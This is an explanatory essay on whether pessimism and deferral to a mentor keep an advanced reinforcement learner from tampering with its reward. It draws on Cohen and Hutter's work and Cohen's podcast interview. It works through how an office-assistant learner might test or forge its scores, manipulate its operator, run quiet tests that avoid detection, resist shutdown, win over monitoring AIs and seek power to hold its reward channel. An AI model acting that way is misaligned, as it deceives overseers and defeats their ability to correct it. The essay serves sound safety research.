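# Whether pessimism and deferral to a mentor stop an advanced learner from tampering with its reward

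## The learner, its reward channel and its mentor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns from rewards. At each step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a number, the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, so it has to learn how its actions affect the observations and rewards it receives. Programmers can supply the rules of chess or Go, but nobody has such a program for the world at large, so a learner that works there has to build its own model from experience. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher then at the University of Oxford, makes this point in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In his "ultimate example" of reinforcement learning, a person at a computer reports how happy they are with the world, and an AI tries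 to improve the world by that person's standards.

In a smaller version of that arrangement, a program works as an office assistant for a small firm, answering mail, booking travel, paying invoices and keeping files. After each task, an operator looks at the result and types a score between 0 and 1 at a keyboard. The score travels through a computer and a network to the assistant, which receives it as reward. The operator is the overseer, the person or system run by people whose judgement determines the reward. The keyboard, computer and network form the reward channel, the physical and computational path by which that judgement reaches the learner as a number.

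The firm wants a well-run office, but the assistant's objective is only to maximize the number it receives as reward. An assistant of modest ability can raise that number only by doing the work, while one that can model the operator and the network may find a way to raise it without doing the work. Reward tampering means interfering with the reward channel or the overseers so that reward no longer measures what its designers intended.

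### Histories, world-models and value

The later arguments depend on definitions from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). At time step $t$, the learner takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t}$ is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. For the office assistant, it contains every message sent, every reply and every score since the first day.

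A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next action. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses the same definition and describes the aim of alignment as a policy whose behaviour matches the user's intentions. The environment alone does not determine those intentions, so the policy with the highest reward need not be the one the firm would choose.

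A world-model, $\nu$, is a hypothesis about everything outside the learner. It gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the whole history and the next action. The learner starts with many world-models and gives each a prior weight $w(\nu)$, with all the weights adding up to 1. It then updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and rescaling:

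$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

A world-model's posterior weight is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one. Suppose that the assistant has two world-models of equal weight, one in which the operator rewards speed and one in which the operator rewards accuracy. It sends a fast, careless reply and receives a reward of 0.9. If the first model gave that outcome a probability of 0.6 and the second gave it 0.2, the posterior weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Two models that have agreed about every step so far keep their relative weights, however much they disagree about actions that the learner has not yet tried. A model in which reward follows the operator's satisfaction can therefore remain plausible alongside one in which reward follows the typed number. *Advanced Artificial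 Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) bases its case for concern on this possibility.

The last definition is value, the expected discounted sum of future rewards that a policy earns in a world-model:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)\,(r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots)\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the probability-weighted average over all futures that can follow the history $h_{<t}$ under the policy $\pi$ and the world-model $\nu$. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

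In an invented office example, honest work earns the assistant a reward of 0.7 at every step, which has a value of 0.7 under the formula at any discount. The assistant could instead spend ten steps, without reward, getting control of the scoring computer, and enter a 1 at every step from then on. That plan has a value of $\gamma^{10}$, or about 0.35 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 0.90 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The assistant therefore tampers only in the second case, when it is more far-sighted. Firms want far-sighted assistants for long projects, but the same foresight can make tampering worthwhile even if the assistant must go without reward at first.

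Much of reinforcement learning uses a simpler setting, the finite-state Markov decision process, in which the environment has a limited number of states and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Cohen and Hutter reject this setting for advanced learners because the exact same state rarely recurs in a complex environment. The environment may also change over time, so that an action that was safe last month is no longer safe. For example, paying a supplier's invoice is routine in March but a serious mistake in June if a thief has taken over the supplier's account in between. A history-based world-model can represent such changes, as well as rules that depend on events long past, such as an operator never trusting the assistant again after a second lie. Most importantly here, it can make predictions about actions that nobody has ever taken, such as a first attempt at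 tampering.

This generality makes the learner an idealisation. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is somewhere in the learner's set of world-models. To make this assumption nearly harmless, they allow an enormous set, which is roughly the set of all probability laws that a computer program can approximate. No practical algorithm can compute posterior weights over such a set, and the learner becomes tractable only when the set is very simple. The theorems therefore describe what near-perfect Bayesian reasoning would achieve. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations would keep the same properties, but they do not prove it.

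### What counts as tampering

A learner can get unearned reward without tampering. Suppose the firm replaces the operator with a rule that gives a point for every answered message, and the assistant starts answering each message with an empty line. The channel works as designed, but the rule is bad. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this gaming the reward function and distinguish it from tampering, in which the learner improperly influences the reward process itself. Earlier work often treated the two together. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for instance, discusses a boat-racing agent that collected reward by going in circles, although the fault was in the scoring.

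A better reward rule fixes gaming but not tampering. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that strategies that act directly on the feedback mechanism can earn high reward under any reward function. Even if an operator's judgement is flawless, the operator still has to enter the score somewhere, and the learner could alter it there.

Everitt and colleagues classify tampering by which part of the reward process the learner influences. Reward-function tampering changes how the process turns information into reward. It includes wireheading, which alters the scoring program or its output, and feedback tampering, which influences how people train or correct that program. Input tampering corrupts the information the scoring depends on but leaves the scoring itself intact. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver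 that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

| Behaviour | What the learner influences | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming a bad rule | Nothing in the reward process | Answers every message with an empty line |
| Wireheading | The scoring program or its output | Overwrites scores on their way from the keyboard |
| Feedback tampering | The people who train or correct the scoring | Flatters or frightens the operator into generous scores |
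| Input tampering | The information behind the score | Shows the operator a false report of finished work |

The office differs from most of the cases that Everitt and colleagues analyse, because the operator's judgement determines the reward instead of a computer program. The learner can therefore get high scores as directly by manipulating the operator as by breaking into the computer, and securing the keyboard does not prevent this manipulation. Manipulation may also be the more familiar route. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence their users' emotions to generate more "likes", which would be tampering if the intended task is to serve useful content.

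No purely physical test can identify reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a small grid on which a learner should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. Two of the tiles switch the reward for each object between plus and minus one. A learner that maximises the reward it receives steps on these tiles until both objects give plus one, and then collects both. In the learner's model these are ordinary tiles. Stepping on them is tampering only because the designers regard the tiles as part of the reward function and assumed that the learner would leave them alone. To forbid tampering outright, a designer would have to write down all such assumptions in advance, including those about what counts as fair persuasion of an operator. The designs discussed below are appealing largely because they do not require such a list.

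### Why exploration needs a mentor

A new learner has a poor world-model and has to try things to improve it. Most theory assumes an ergodic environment, in which the learner can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. An office is not ergodic, because if the assistant deletes the only copy of the archive or sends the client list to a competitor, no later action can undo it.

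Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop the ergodic assumption. They start from a standard goal for learners, strong asymptotic optimality, which requires the value of the learner's policy to converge, in every computable environment, to the best value still attainable from its current position. A learner can meet this standard even after falling into a trap from which nothing good is attainable. They prove that even this weak standard is dangerous.

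The proof supposes that a learner tries some course of action a number of times and then stops for good. Some computable environment matches the true one so far, except that one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The learner's history does not rule out this environment, and the standard requires good performance there too, so the learner has to try again. The same argument applies after every further attempt, so the learner tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these courses has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing a disaster each time, the chance of avoiding disaster through $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Every event must therefore either happen or become permanently inaccessible. If the event is the learner's own destruction,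 the learner ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it cannot even destroy itself.

The theorem covers any event, including seizing the reward channel. But its proof assumes that near-maximal reward forever is not available in the true environment, and stable tampering might make it available. If such tampering stays reliably possible, a learner whose value must converge to the best attainable has to tamper.

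A learner can avoid this outcome by exploring less. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 before some unknown date and 1 after it. Under the learner's prior, there is a one-quarter probability that the date has already passed and a one-half probability that it never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has a value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But after a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt has a value of at most about 0.46, so a learner that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs stops experimenting. Stopping is sensible in a dangerous world, but the learner may never discover a better way of working, and it is not guaranteed to perform well.

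Cohen and colleagues propose instead to leave exploration to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose actions in the learner's place. For example, when the assistant has much to learn about an unfamiliar kind of task, an experienced office manager takes the next steps and the assistant watches the results. The mentor need not be brilliant, but the firm must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the disasters the firm fears. Cohen and colleagues prove that their learner, Mentee, eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero.

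They also tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which any cell could hold a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and more than three learners that explored on their own until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. The test was small and the mentor had perfect knowledge of the only danger, so the result supports the mechanism more than it supports any forecast about offices.

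Only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it is not deferring to the mentor, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could then lead it to disaster. An assistant may overwrite its scores even when it is not exploring, because overwriting them has the higher value in its world-model. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes the same behaviour in a Bayesian learner that maximises observed reward and corrupts its reward when that is the easiest way to increase it.

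Cohen and Hutter therefore keep the mentor and change how the learner plans when it acts for itself. It chooses the policy with the best worst case among its most probable world-models. They suggest informally that this could discourage wireheading, but say they have not settled the matter. The question is whether planning for the worst case, with a mentor available, keeps the learner from tampering when its own world-model assigns tampering a higher value than honest work.

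## Why reward data leave tampering attractive

A learner can come to value tampering above honest work without ever having tampered or been rewarded for trying. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen and colleagues trace this to an ambiguity in reward. Designers send a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and the learner must work out what. It may conclude that they are satisfied by the reward being sent, and no observation can refute this.

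### The box and the camera

Cohen explains the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea with a thought experiment that sets aside most other difficulties. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is never wrong. A camera points at the box's screen, a character-recognition program reads the digits, and a computer gives the learner that number as reward.

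Because the box is always right, nobody can blame a bad outcome on a badly chosen goal. Cohen sees no clear way to replace the box with a written instruction to make the world better. The learner would then have its actions, its observations and a string of text, and the text would still have to be turned into a program that selects actions as its writer intended. He has seen no convincing proposal for doing this, though he does not claim it is impossible. Economic statistics would not avoid the difficulty either, since they also have to reach the learner through some physical system.

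Everything the learner has seen fits both a distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera sees. The names, which Cohen takes from a philosophical puzzle called the problem of distal content, refer to how far the source of reward lies from the learner's own computation. Other models place the source closer still, such as one in which reward equals the number sent down a wire after the recognition program has run. For the office assistant, the distal model ties reward to the operator's satisfaction, and the proximal model to the number typed at the keyboard.

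As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models give the same probability to every observation and reward, so even a million rewards leave their relative weights unchanged. Accidents can shift the weights, and tend to shift them toward the proximal model. If an operator praises a report and then types 0.09 instead of 0.9, the assistant receives 0.09. A model in which reward depends on the typed number easily fits this, while a model in which reward depends on satisfaction needs an added exception.

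The learner could test which model is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The camera would read the paper, and the learner would receive that number as reward, which would refute the distal model's prediction and confirm the proximal model's. The test cannot come out the other way, because the hardware delivers whatever number the camera sees.

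A learner convinced of the distal model would be safer, but how much safer depends on what the reward measures. In the magic-box case, it would try to make the world better, since the number measures how good the world is. Cohen adds that it might still seek power to make sure things go well. An office assistant convinced that its reward follows the operator's satisfaction would have no reason to forge scores, but it could still satisfy the operator by flattering or misleading them.

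### Six assumptions

Whether a learner would run such a test, and what it would do afterwards, depends on assumptions that Cohen sets out in the interview. They concern a sufficiently advanced learner:

1. It forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of information.
3. It does not consider the distal model so much more plausible from the outset that it ignores the proximal one.
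4. It can test the two models against each other at a small cost.
5. With a rich enough set of possible actions, some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of a learner that plays a long sequence of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to guess what earns reward and test those guesses. He thinks many difficult and valuable jobs are similar, because what counts as success becomes clear only during the work.

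Rational planning does not always lead to a test. A test is a waste of time if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter. If the two are comparably plausible and the learner will be acting for a long while, a test that takes little effort is obviously worthwhile. Cohen does not think every advanced learner must plan this way, since he has designed a pessimistic one that does not. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce learners that do, unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

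The assumptions about control and about winning explain why a successful test could lead to something much worse than a forged score. Once the learner adopts the proximal model, its best plan is to make sure that nothing ever interferes with the number the camera sees. It will act even if doing so only raises the probability of maximal reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. Cohen gives defence against comets as an example. Such actions would use energy, some of which people would want for growing food, and he expects people to lose the competition for it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe the general incentive to gain arbitrary power in order to intervene in the provision of reward.

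The assumption about control is harder to check than the others because it concerns what is physically and socially possible rather than how a learner reasons. Cohen says the argument's uncertainty about the future lies in its assumptions, so someone who doubts the conclusion has to say which assumption will fail, and for which learners.

### What a test is worth

As an illustration, the office assistant might have a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and give the proximal model a weight of 0.6 and the distal model 0.4. Honest work has a value of 0.8 in both models. Tampering has a value of 1 in the proximal model. In the distal model, tampering earns 0 for one step, then the assistant sees that the tampering has failed and returns to honest work, for a value of $0.99 \times 0.8 = 0.792$.

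| Plan | Value in the proximal model | Value in the distal model | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tamper forever, whatever happens | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tamper once, and return to honest work if it fails | 1 | 0.792 | about 0.917 |

The assistant tests tampering because the test is worth $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.792$, or about 0.917, while honest work is worth only 0.8. The test is worth more because the assistant can learn from the result and stop. If it had to commit to tampering forever, it would choose honest work unless the proximal model had a weight above 0.8. With a test it can abandon, it loses at most 0.008 in value and might gain 0.2. A pessimistic learner that took both models into account would value the same test at its worst outcome, 0.792, and keep working honestly.

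Under the same assumptions, with $h$ for the value of honest work, testing is better than honest work whenever

$$\frac{w_{\text{prox}}}{w_{\text{dist}}} > \frac{h\,(1-\gamma)}{1-h}$$

In the office example the right-hand side is 0.04, so the assistant tests unless it considers the distal model at least 25 times as likely as the proximal one. With a $\gamma$ of 0.999, that figure rises to 250. A more far-sighted learner will test even when it thinks success is unlikely, because it counts the benefit over a longer period. The firm could make honest work more attractive by rewarding it more. If honest work were worth 0.95, then at the original discount the assistant would not test if it considered the distal model more than about five times as likely as the proximal one. But if the operator gives nearly the maximum reward for everything, the assistant learns little about which work is good.

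The assistant's calculation includes a return to honest work, but the firm cannot count on it. The assistant receives whatever number is in the channel, so a successful forgery brings a reward of 1. If the proximal model assigned that result a probability of 0.99 and the distal model assigned it 0.01, the weight of the proximal model rises from 0.6 to about 0.993 in a single step, and the assistant then has no reason to return to honest work.

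### Whether trained learners pursue reward

The calculation applies to a learner that chooses its actions by their expected reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that trained systems do not, in general, optimise reward, and the hosts of Hear This Idea put this objection to Cohen. They compare training with dog breeding. A breeder picks the dog in a litter of ten that does a trick best, breeds from it, and repeats this for many generations. The dogs become very good at the trick, though none of them knows about the selection. Training may likewise produce an assistant that is disposed to pay invoices correctly without aiming for high scores.

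Cohen answers with the video games again. A learner that has to find out what each new game requires must treat something it observes as evidence about its goal, such as the score on the screen or, for a chatbot, a user's remark that an answer was perfect. That signal has to be physically present somewhere, so the learner can interfere with it. Cohen calls such a signal reward whether or not the programmers do. He also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person could without trying to get it.

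The hosts then point out that natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser, and that better training algorithms will be much faster to discard policies that miss out on reward. Evolution also has to test each disposition on real people, while a training algorithm with a learned model of the world can test a policy on imagined cases. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted human behaviour to them, but an algorithm could simulate them before they became common.

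These replies do not settle the matter. As the video-game case shows, a versatile learner must use some signal to find out what to do, but it can use a signal as evidence without wanting the signal for its own sake. A new employee may study a manager's comments to learn what the manager wants and still regard a forged comment as worthless. Cohen says that a game-playing agent that attends to its score would probably try to interfere with its observation of that score if it were convinced that its goal was to maximise the score. Turner objects that training need not produce that conviction. High reward in training is weak evidence for either side, because a policy that pursues the task and a policy that pursues reward may earn the same reward when tampering is impossible. Cohen's point about simulation matters here because a training algorithm that included simulated cases of successful tampering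 would favour the policy that pursues reward.

Whether a learner seeks reward also depends on its algorithm. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that Turner considers the premises behind reward-seeking too narrow to apply to future learners as they grow more powerful. It also reports that the writer gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The questioner asks for proofs or, failing that, experiments that would show when each view is right. The Bayesian learner defined earlier does optimise reward, because it calculates the expected reward of each policy and picks the highest. Turner's objection therefore limits which real systems the argument covers but does not affect the argument about the idealised learner.

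### How simple the intended explanation is

Even a learner that does maximise reward will not test a hypothesis it considers negligible. Cohen accepts that this can happen and gives the example of chess. A program that has only ever seen chess positions can explain its rewards by the rule that winning brings reward. The proximal model has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and how that computer records a win. That model is so much more complicated that a rational learner would spend no time on it. Cohen adds that it is hard to see how the program could test it anyway, since it can only make chess moves.

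An office assistant, by contrast, needs detailed knowledge of computers, networks and people to do its job, so its world-model already contains the keyboard and the path from the keyboard to itself. Stating that reward comes from the typed number adds little to the description. The distal model may even be the longer of the two, because it must describe how the operator's satisfaction leads to a high typed number, and satisfaction is harder to define than a typed number.

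A standard prior makes the comparison exact by halving a model's weight for every additional bit needed to write it down. To prevent a test in the office illustration, the distal model has to be 25 times as likely as the proximal model, so it must be about 4.6 bits shorter. With a $\gamma$ of 0.999, it must be about 8 bits shorter. In the chess case the proximal model is probably longer by far more than that, but in the office the difference could easily be smaller, or the proximal model could be the shorter one. The numbers depend on the language used to write the models, so they cannot prove that a particular assistant will test.

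The designers could try to lengthen the proximal model. One of the hosts suggests covering the camera with a sheet of paper a few times during training and telling the learner that these numbers are not its real reward. Cohen points out that the correction also has to reach the learner somehow, for example when someone presses a button. The proximal model then becomes slightly longer, with reward equal to the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button, and it still fits all the data. Cohen leaves open the possibility that many such complications could bias a learner enough towards the distal model, and says he would like people to study it. Each new rule would have to lengthen the proximal model more than the distal one, and the advantage needed grows with the learner's foresight.

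A strong bias could also make a learner less capable. Cohen expects this when a learner becomes certain of one of two explanations that its past data supported equally well. Cohen's example is a learner trained in a video game where the goal, a star, is always on the right-hand side of the screen. In a new level with the star on the left, a learner that is certain it should go right will fail. A more open-minded learner would try the likelier explanation and correct itself after seeing the reward. The designers would therefore have to limit the bias to the source of the reward and keep the learner open-minded about almost everything else.

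The magic box is only one case, and some goals may be easier to convey than others. In *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, a list of his Effective Altruism Forum contributions, Cohen says it is important how natural an intended goal is compared with doing whatever maximises reward, and refers to the 2022 paper's treatment of arbitrary reward protocols. In the interview, he says the same ambiguity would appear with other ways of giving reward. A proximal model always exists because every protocol has some physical implementation, but its weight depends on the protocol and on what else the learner has to understand.

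### Costly and detectable tests

Tests may also be impossible or lose the learner too much reward. Many systems receive rewards only during training, and a learner that no longer sees its reward cannot find out whether a forgery worked. In the office illustration, it would have to choose between honest work and permanent tampering, and it would work honestly. Cohen answers that such a learner will be of limited use where it has to discover new goals while operating. A learner that cares only about the next few rewards may also lose too much from even a short experiment. For one that plans years ahead, Cohen thinks it very likely that a brilliant search will find a test that loses little reward. For example, the assistant could alter one score out of thousands by a tenth and see what reward it receives.

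Detection is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that, in either model, the firm has a probability $d$ of noticing the attempt and switching the assistant off before it collects any more reward. The value of the test then falls to about $0.917 \times (1-d)$. This is less than the value of honest work once $d$ exceeds roughly 0.13, so in this illustration a one-in-seven chance of being caught is enough to deter the assistant.

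Cohen largely agrees about weaker learners. One host suggests that an advanced learner would simply change the memory cell that holds its reward, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replies that the change would last only until someone noticed and shut the machine down, so it is a poor plan for long-term reward unless the learner can also keep people away. He also doubts that a milder form of the argument applies to learners that cannot overpower their overseers, because people would switch them off if they did anything that looked bad.

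Deterrence therefore works only while the learner expects the firm to catch it. As the learner becomes more capable, it may find a test that nobody will notice, or become able to resist being switched off. Its earlier behaviour gives little warning, because the firm could see years of honest work both from a learner that would never tamper and from one that has correctly judged tampering too risky.

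Cohen thinks that using other artificial learners as monitors instead of people fails if these guards are themselves advanced reward maximisers, because they would tamper if they could. A more capable learner could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them if they raise no alarm, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. The firm might instead reward a guard only for thwarting the other learner, but Cohen considers this arrangement unstable. He compares it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court, whose shots would have to collide above the basket every time, though he admits that he has no real justification for the comparison. He worries more concretely that both learners may act mainly by persuading the same human, and that whichever loses that person's trust loses most of its influence.

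## Pessimism, and what changes when the learner is confident that tampering pays

Monitoring and the threat of shutdown deter a learner only while it expects to be caught. Pessimism is meant to work even when nobody could stop the learner, because it changes how the learner compares plans. In the office illustration, the assistant tested tampering because it averaged over its two world-models, and a large gain in the proximal model outweighed a tiny loss in the distal one. A pessimistic learner instead takes its most probable world-models, values each plan by its worst result in any of them, and picks the plan whose worst result is best.

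### The top set and the worst case

The designers fix a pessimism level, $\beta$, between 0 and 1. At each step the learner ranks its world-models by posterior weight, with $\nu^1$ the most probable, $\nu^2$ the next, and so on. It goes down the list until the total weight exceeds $\beta$, and the models it has collected form the top set, $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$:

$$k_t^\beta = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} w(\nu^i \mid h_{<t}) > \beta\Big\}, \qquad \mathcal{M}_t^\beta = \{\nu^1, \ldots, \nu^{k_t^\beta}\}$$

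Suppose the proximal model has a weight of 0.6 and the distal model 0.4. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the top set contains only the proximal model, since 0.6 exceeds 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the top set contains both.

The pessimistic value of a policy, $U_t^\beta(\pi)$, is its lowest value in any world-model of the top set. The learner follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value:

$$U_t^\beta(\pi) = \min\big\{V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) : \nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta\big\}, \qquad \pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\, U_t^\beta(\pi)$$

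Here $\Pi$ is the set of deterministic policies, which never choose at random. The learner takes only the first action of the chosen policy. It then sees the result, updates its weights, builds a new top set and plans again.

Different plans can have different worst cases, as Cohen explains on Hear This Idea. If the assistant is considering a discount for every client, the worst model may be one in which the firm runs short of cash, while for a price increase it may be one in which the clients leave. The assistant judges each plan by its worst model, so the procedure resembles a game against an opponent who sees the plan and then chooses the world. The opponent can choose only among worlds that fit the assistant's experience fairly well.

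Earlier methods for robust planning also prepared for the worst case within some margin of error, but they required the learner to know roughly what every action does in every state. Cohen and Hutter object that a learner could know this only after observing every failure it was supposed to avoid. In the office example, the assistant would have to see tampering happen before it could plan robustly against it. Cohen and Hutter started from Peter Sunehag and Hutter's design for an optimistic learner, which values each plan by its best case to encourage exploration. An optimistic assistant would value the tampering test at 1 and run it immediately.

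The learner is pessimistic across world-models, but within each model it still uses expected value, so it treats a coin toss between rewards of 0 and 1 like a certain reward of 0.5. This matters because a single world-model can contain all the uncertainty about tampering. In one such model, reward has a 0.6 chance of following the typed number and a 0.4 chance of following the operator's satisfaction, and which one it follows was settled by chance before the assistant's first day. The test is worth about 0.917 in this model, as it was for the learner that averaged. If this were the only model in the top set, the pessimistic assistant would run the test. Pessimism can change that decision only if the set also includes the distal model as a separate model.

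Cohen and Hutter also give an algorithm that approximates their policy, and it is slightly more pessimistic than the policy's formula. The formula assigns one world-model to the whole future of a plan, while the algorithm takes the minimum over world-models again at every future step. Suppose a plan has two unfamiliar steps, and one model assigns a loss to the first while another assigns a loss to the second. The formula counts only the larger loss, but the algorithm counts both. The two methods agree on the tampering test because all of the loss falls on the first step.

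### How a distal model restrains the learner

Cohen and Hutter argue in an informal appendix that pessimism discourages tampering. They imagine an operator in Oxford who evaluates a learner by entering numbers at a keyboard. The learner's proximal and distal models both contain a very detailed simulation of the real world, and differ only in whether reward depends on the numbers entered at the simulated keyboard (proximal) or on the simulated operator's satisfaction (distal). Both models can gain substantial posterior weight, and a plain Bayesian learner would test one against the other.

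If the distal model is in the top set, a pessimistic learner has to take its verdict on tampering into account. A minimum over a set can never be higher than any one member's value, so for every policy $\pi$,

$$U_t^\beta(\pi) \;\le\; V_{\text{dist}}^\pi(h_{<t})$$

The pessimistic value of tampering therefore can't exceed its value in the distal model, however much reward it earns in the proximal model. Cohen and Hutter presume that its value in the distal model is low because the operators would not be satisfied with a learner that had seized their keyboard.

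A low cap restrains the learner only if another action has a higher pessimistic value. In the forum post that presents Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen argues that ordinary good work does. The learner can satisfy the operators with such work, and they will then press the right keys, so the learner earns a high reward in both models. Cohen adds that the mentor's demonstrations should by then have made all the top models roughly accurate about what ordinary actions do. Without those demonstrations, some top model might predict disaster from answering a letter, and honest work would have a low pessimistic value too.

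In a comment on the same post, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah gives an example of why an agent must plan in a risk-averse way as well as recognize its uncertainty. An agent that meets a lava tile for the first time can correctly conclude that it does not know whether the tile is good or bad. But its expected reward for stepping on the tile may still be 0, the same as for any neutral tile, so an agent that maximizes expected reward has no reason to avoid it.

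Taking each plan's worst result instead of its average shows how strong the restraint is in the office.

| Plan | Average over weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Worst case over both models |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tamper once, and return to honest work if it fails | about 0.917 | 0.792 |
| Tamper forever, whatever happens | 0.6 | 0 |

With both models in the top set, the assistant works honestly. But honest work comes out ahead by only 0.008, the value of the one step of reward lost when a test fails. The informal argument is strongest against a lasting seizure of the keyboard, which is worth nothing in the distal model. It is much weaker against a brief experiment, and a capable learner would look for a brief one.

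A learner that calculates values exactly always takes the higher one, so a margin of 0.008 works as well as 0.8. A learner that approximates them may miss a difference that small. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm is guaranteed only to choose an action within some $\varepsilon$ of the best, so the designers must set $\varepsilon$ below 0.008 to rule out the test. At a discount of 0.99, even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.008 requires the algorithm to look 481 steps ahead and consider every possible history of that length. At a discount of 0.999, the margin shrinks to 0.0008, because one lost step matters less to a learner that plans further ahead.

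The margin can also disappear. Suppose the assistant finishes its work as usual, then changes the operator's score from 0.8 to 0.7 on its way through the network to see what arrives. If this test takes no working time and the operator never notices, the assistant loses nothing in the distal model, because the operator is as satisfied as before. The test and honest work then both have a pessimistic value of 0.8. Cohen and Hutter let their learner break ties arbitrarily, so the rule itself does not favour honesty here.

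A larger top set can restore the margin by including harsher versions of the distal model. Suppose the assistant gives 0.6 to the proximal model and 0.35 to a lenient distal model, in which the operator overlooks a brief forgery. The remaining 0.05 goes to a strict distal model, in which the operator always discovers a forgery and scores everything afterwards 0. With a $\beta$ of 0.9, the top set leaves out the strict model, and the margin is 0.008 as before. With a $\beta$ of 0.96, the top set includes the strict model and the test has a pessimistic value of 0, so honest work is better by the full 0.8. Protection against quiet tests therefore depends less on whether the top set includes a distal model at all than on whether it includes a version in which even a quiet test goes badly.

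Cohen expects the keyboard argument to need a much lower $\beta$ than a strong formal guarantee against a catastrophe such as everyone's death would. A model in which reward follows the operators' satisfaction is a natural hypothesis with substantial weight, whereas the theorem on unprecedented events relies on world-models made specially for the event. Taking over the world to control the keyboard would plainly dissatisfy the operators in almost any distal model. Cohen's expectation concerns a learner that does this, so it does not carry over directly to quiet tests.

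In the appendix, Cohen and Hutter give two informal arguments, a worrying one for why a learner would tamper and a reassuring one for why a pessimistic learner would refrain. In the spirit of pessimism, they want the worrying argument taken more seriously and the reassuring one held to a higher standard of rigour. They do not claim to have settled the matter. They offer the appendix as a reason to find pessimism interesting, and their theorems do not depend on it.

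### The confidence threshold

Everything above assumes that the distal model is in the top set. Suppose the assistant becomes more confident that reward follows the typed number, and gives the proximal model a weight of 0.97 and the distal model 0.03. With a $\beta$ of 0.95, the proximal model alone exceeds the required weight. Tampering then has a pessimistic value of 1, against 0.8 for honest work, so the assistant tampers. With a $\beta$ of 0.98, a weight of 0.97 is not enough, so the assistant adds the distal model. The pessimistic value of the test falls back to 0.792, and the assistant works honestly.

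A simple condition guarantees that a given world-model is in the top set. Suppose that a model $\nu$ were missing. All the models in the top set would then come from the remainder, whose weights add up to $1 - w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$. But the top set's weight has to exceed $\beta$, which is impossible if $\beta$ is already larger than that sum. Hence

$$\beta > 1 - w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\Longrightarrow\; \nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta$$

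For a distal model with a weight of 0.03, any $\beta$ above 0.97 is enough. Cohen and Hutter use the same condition in the proof of their safety theorem.

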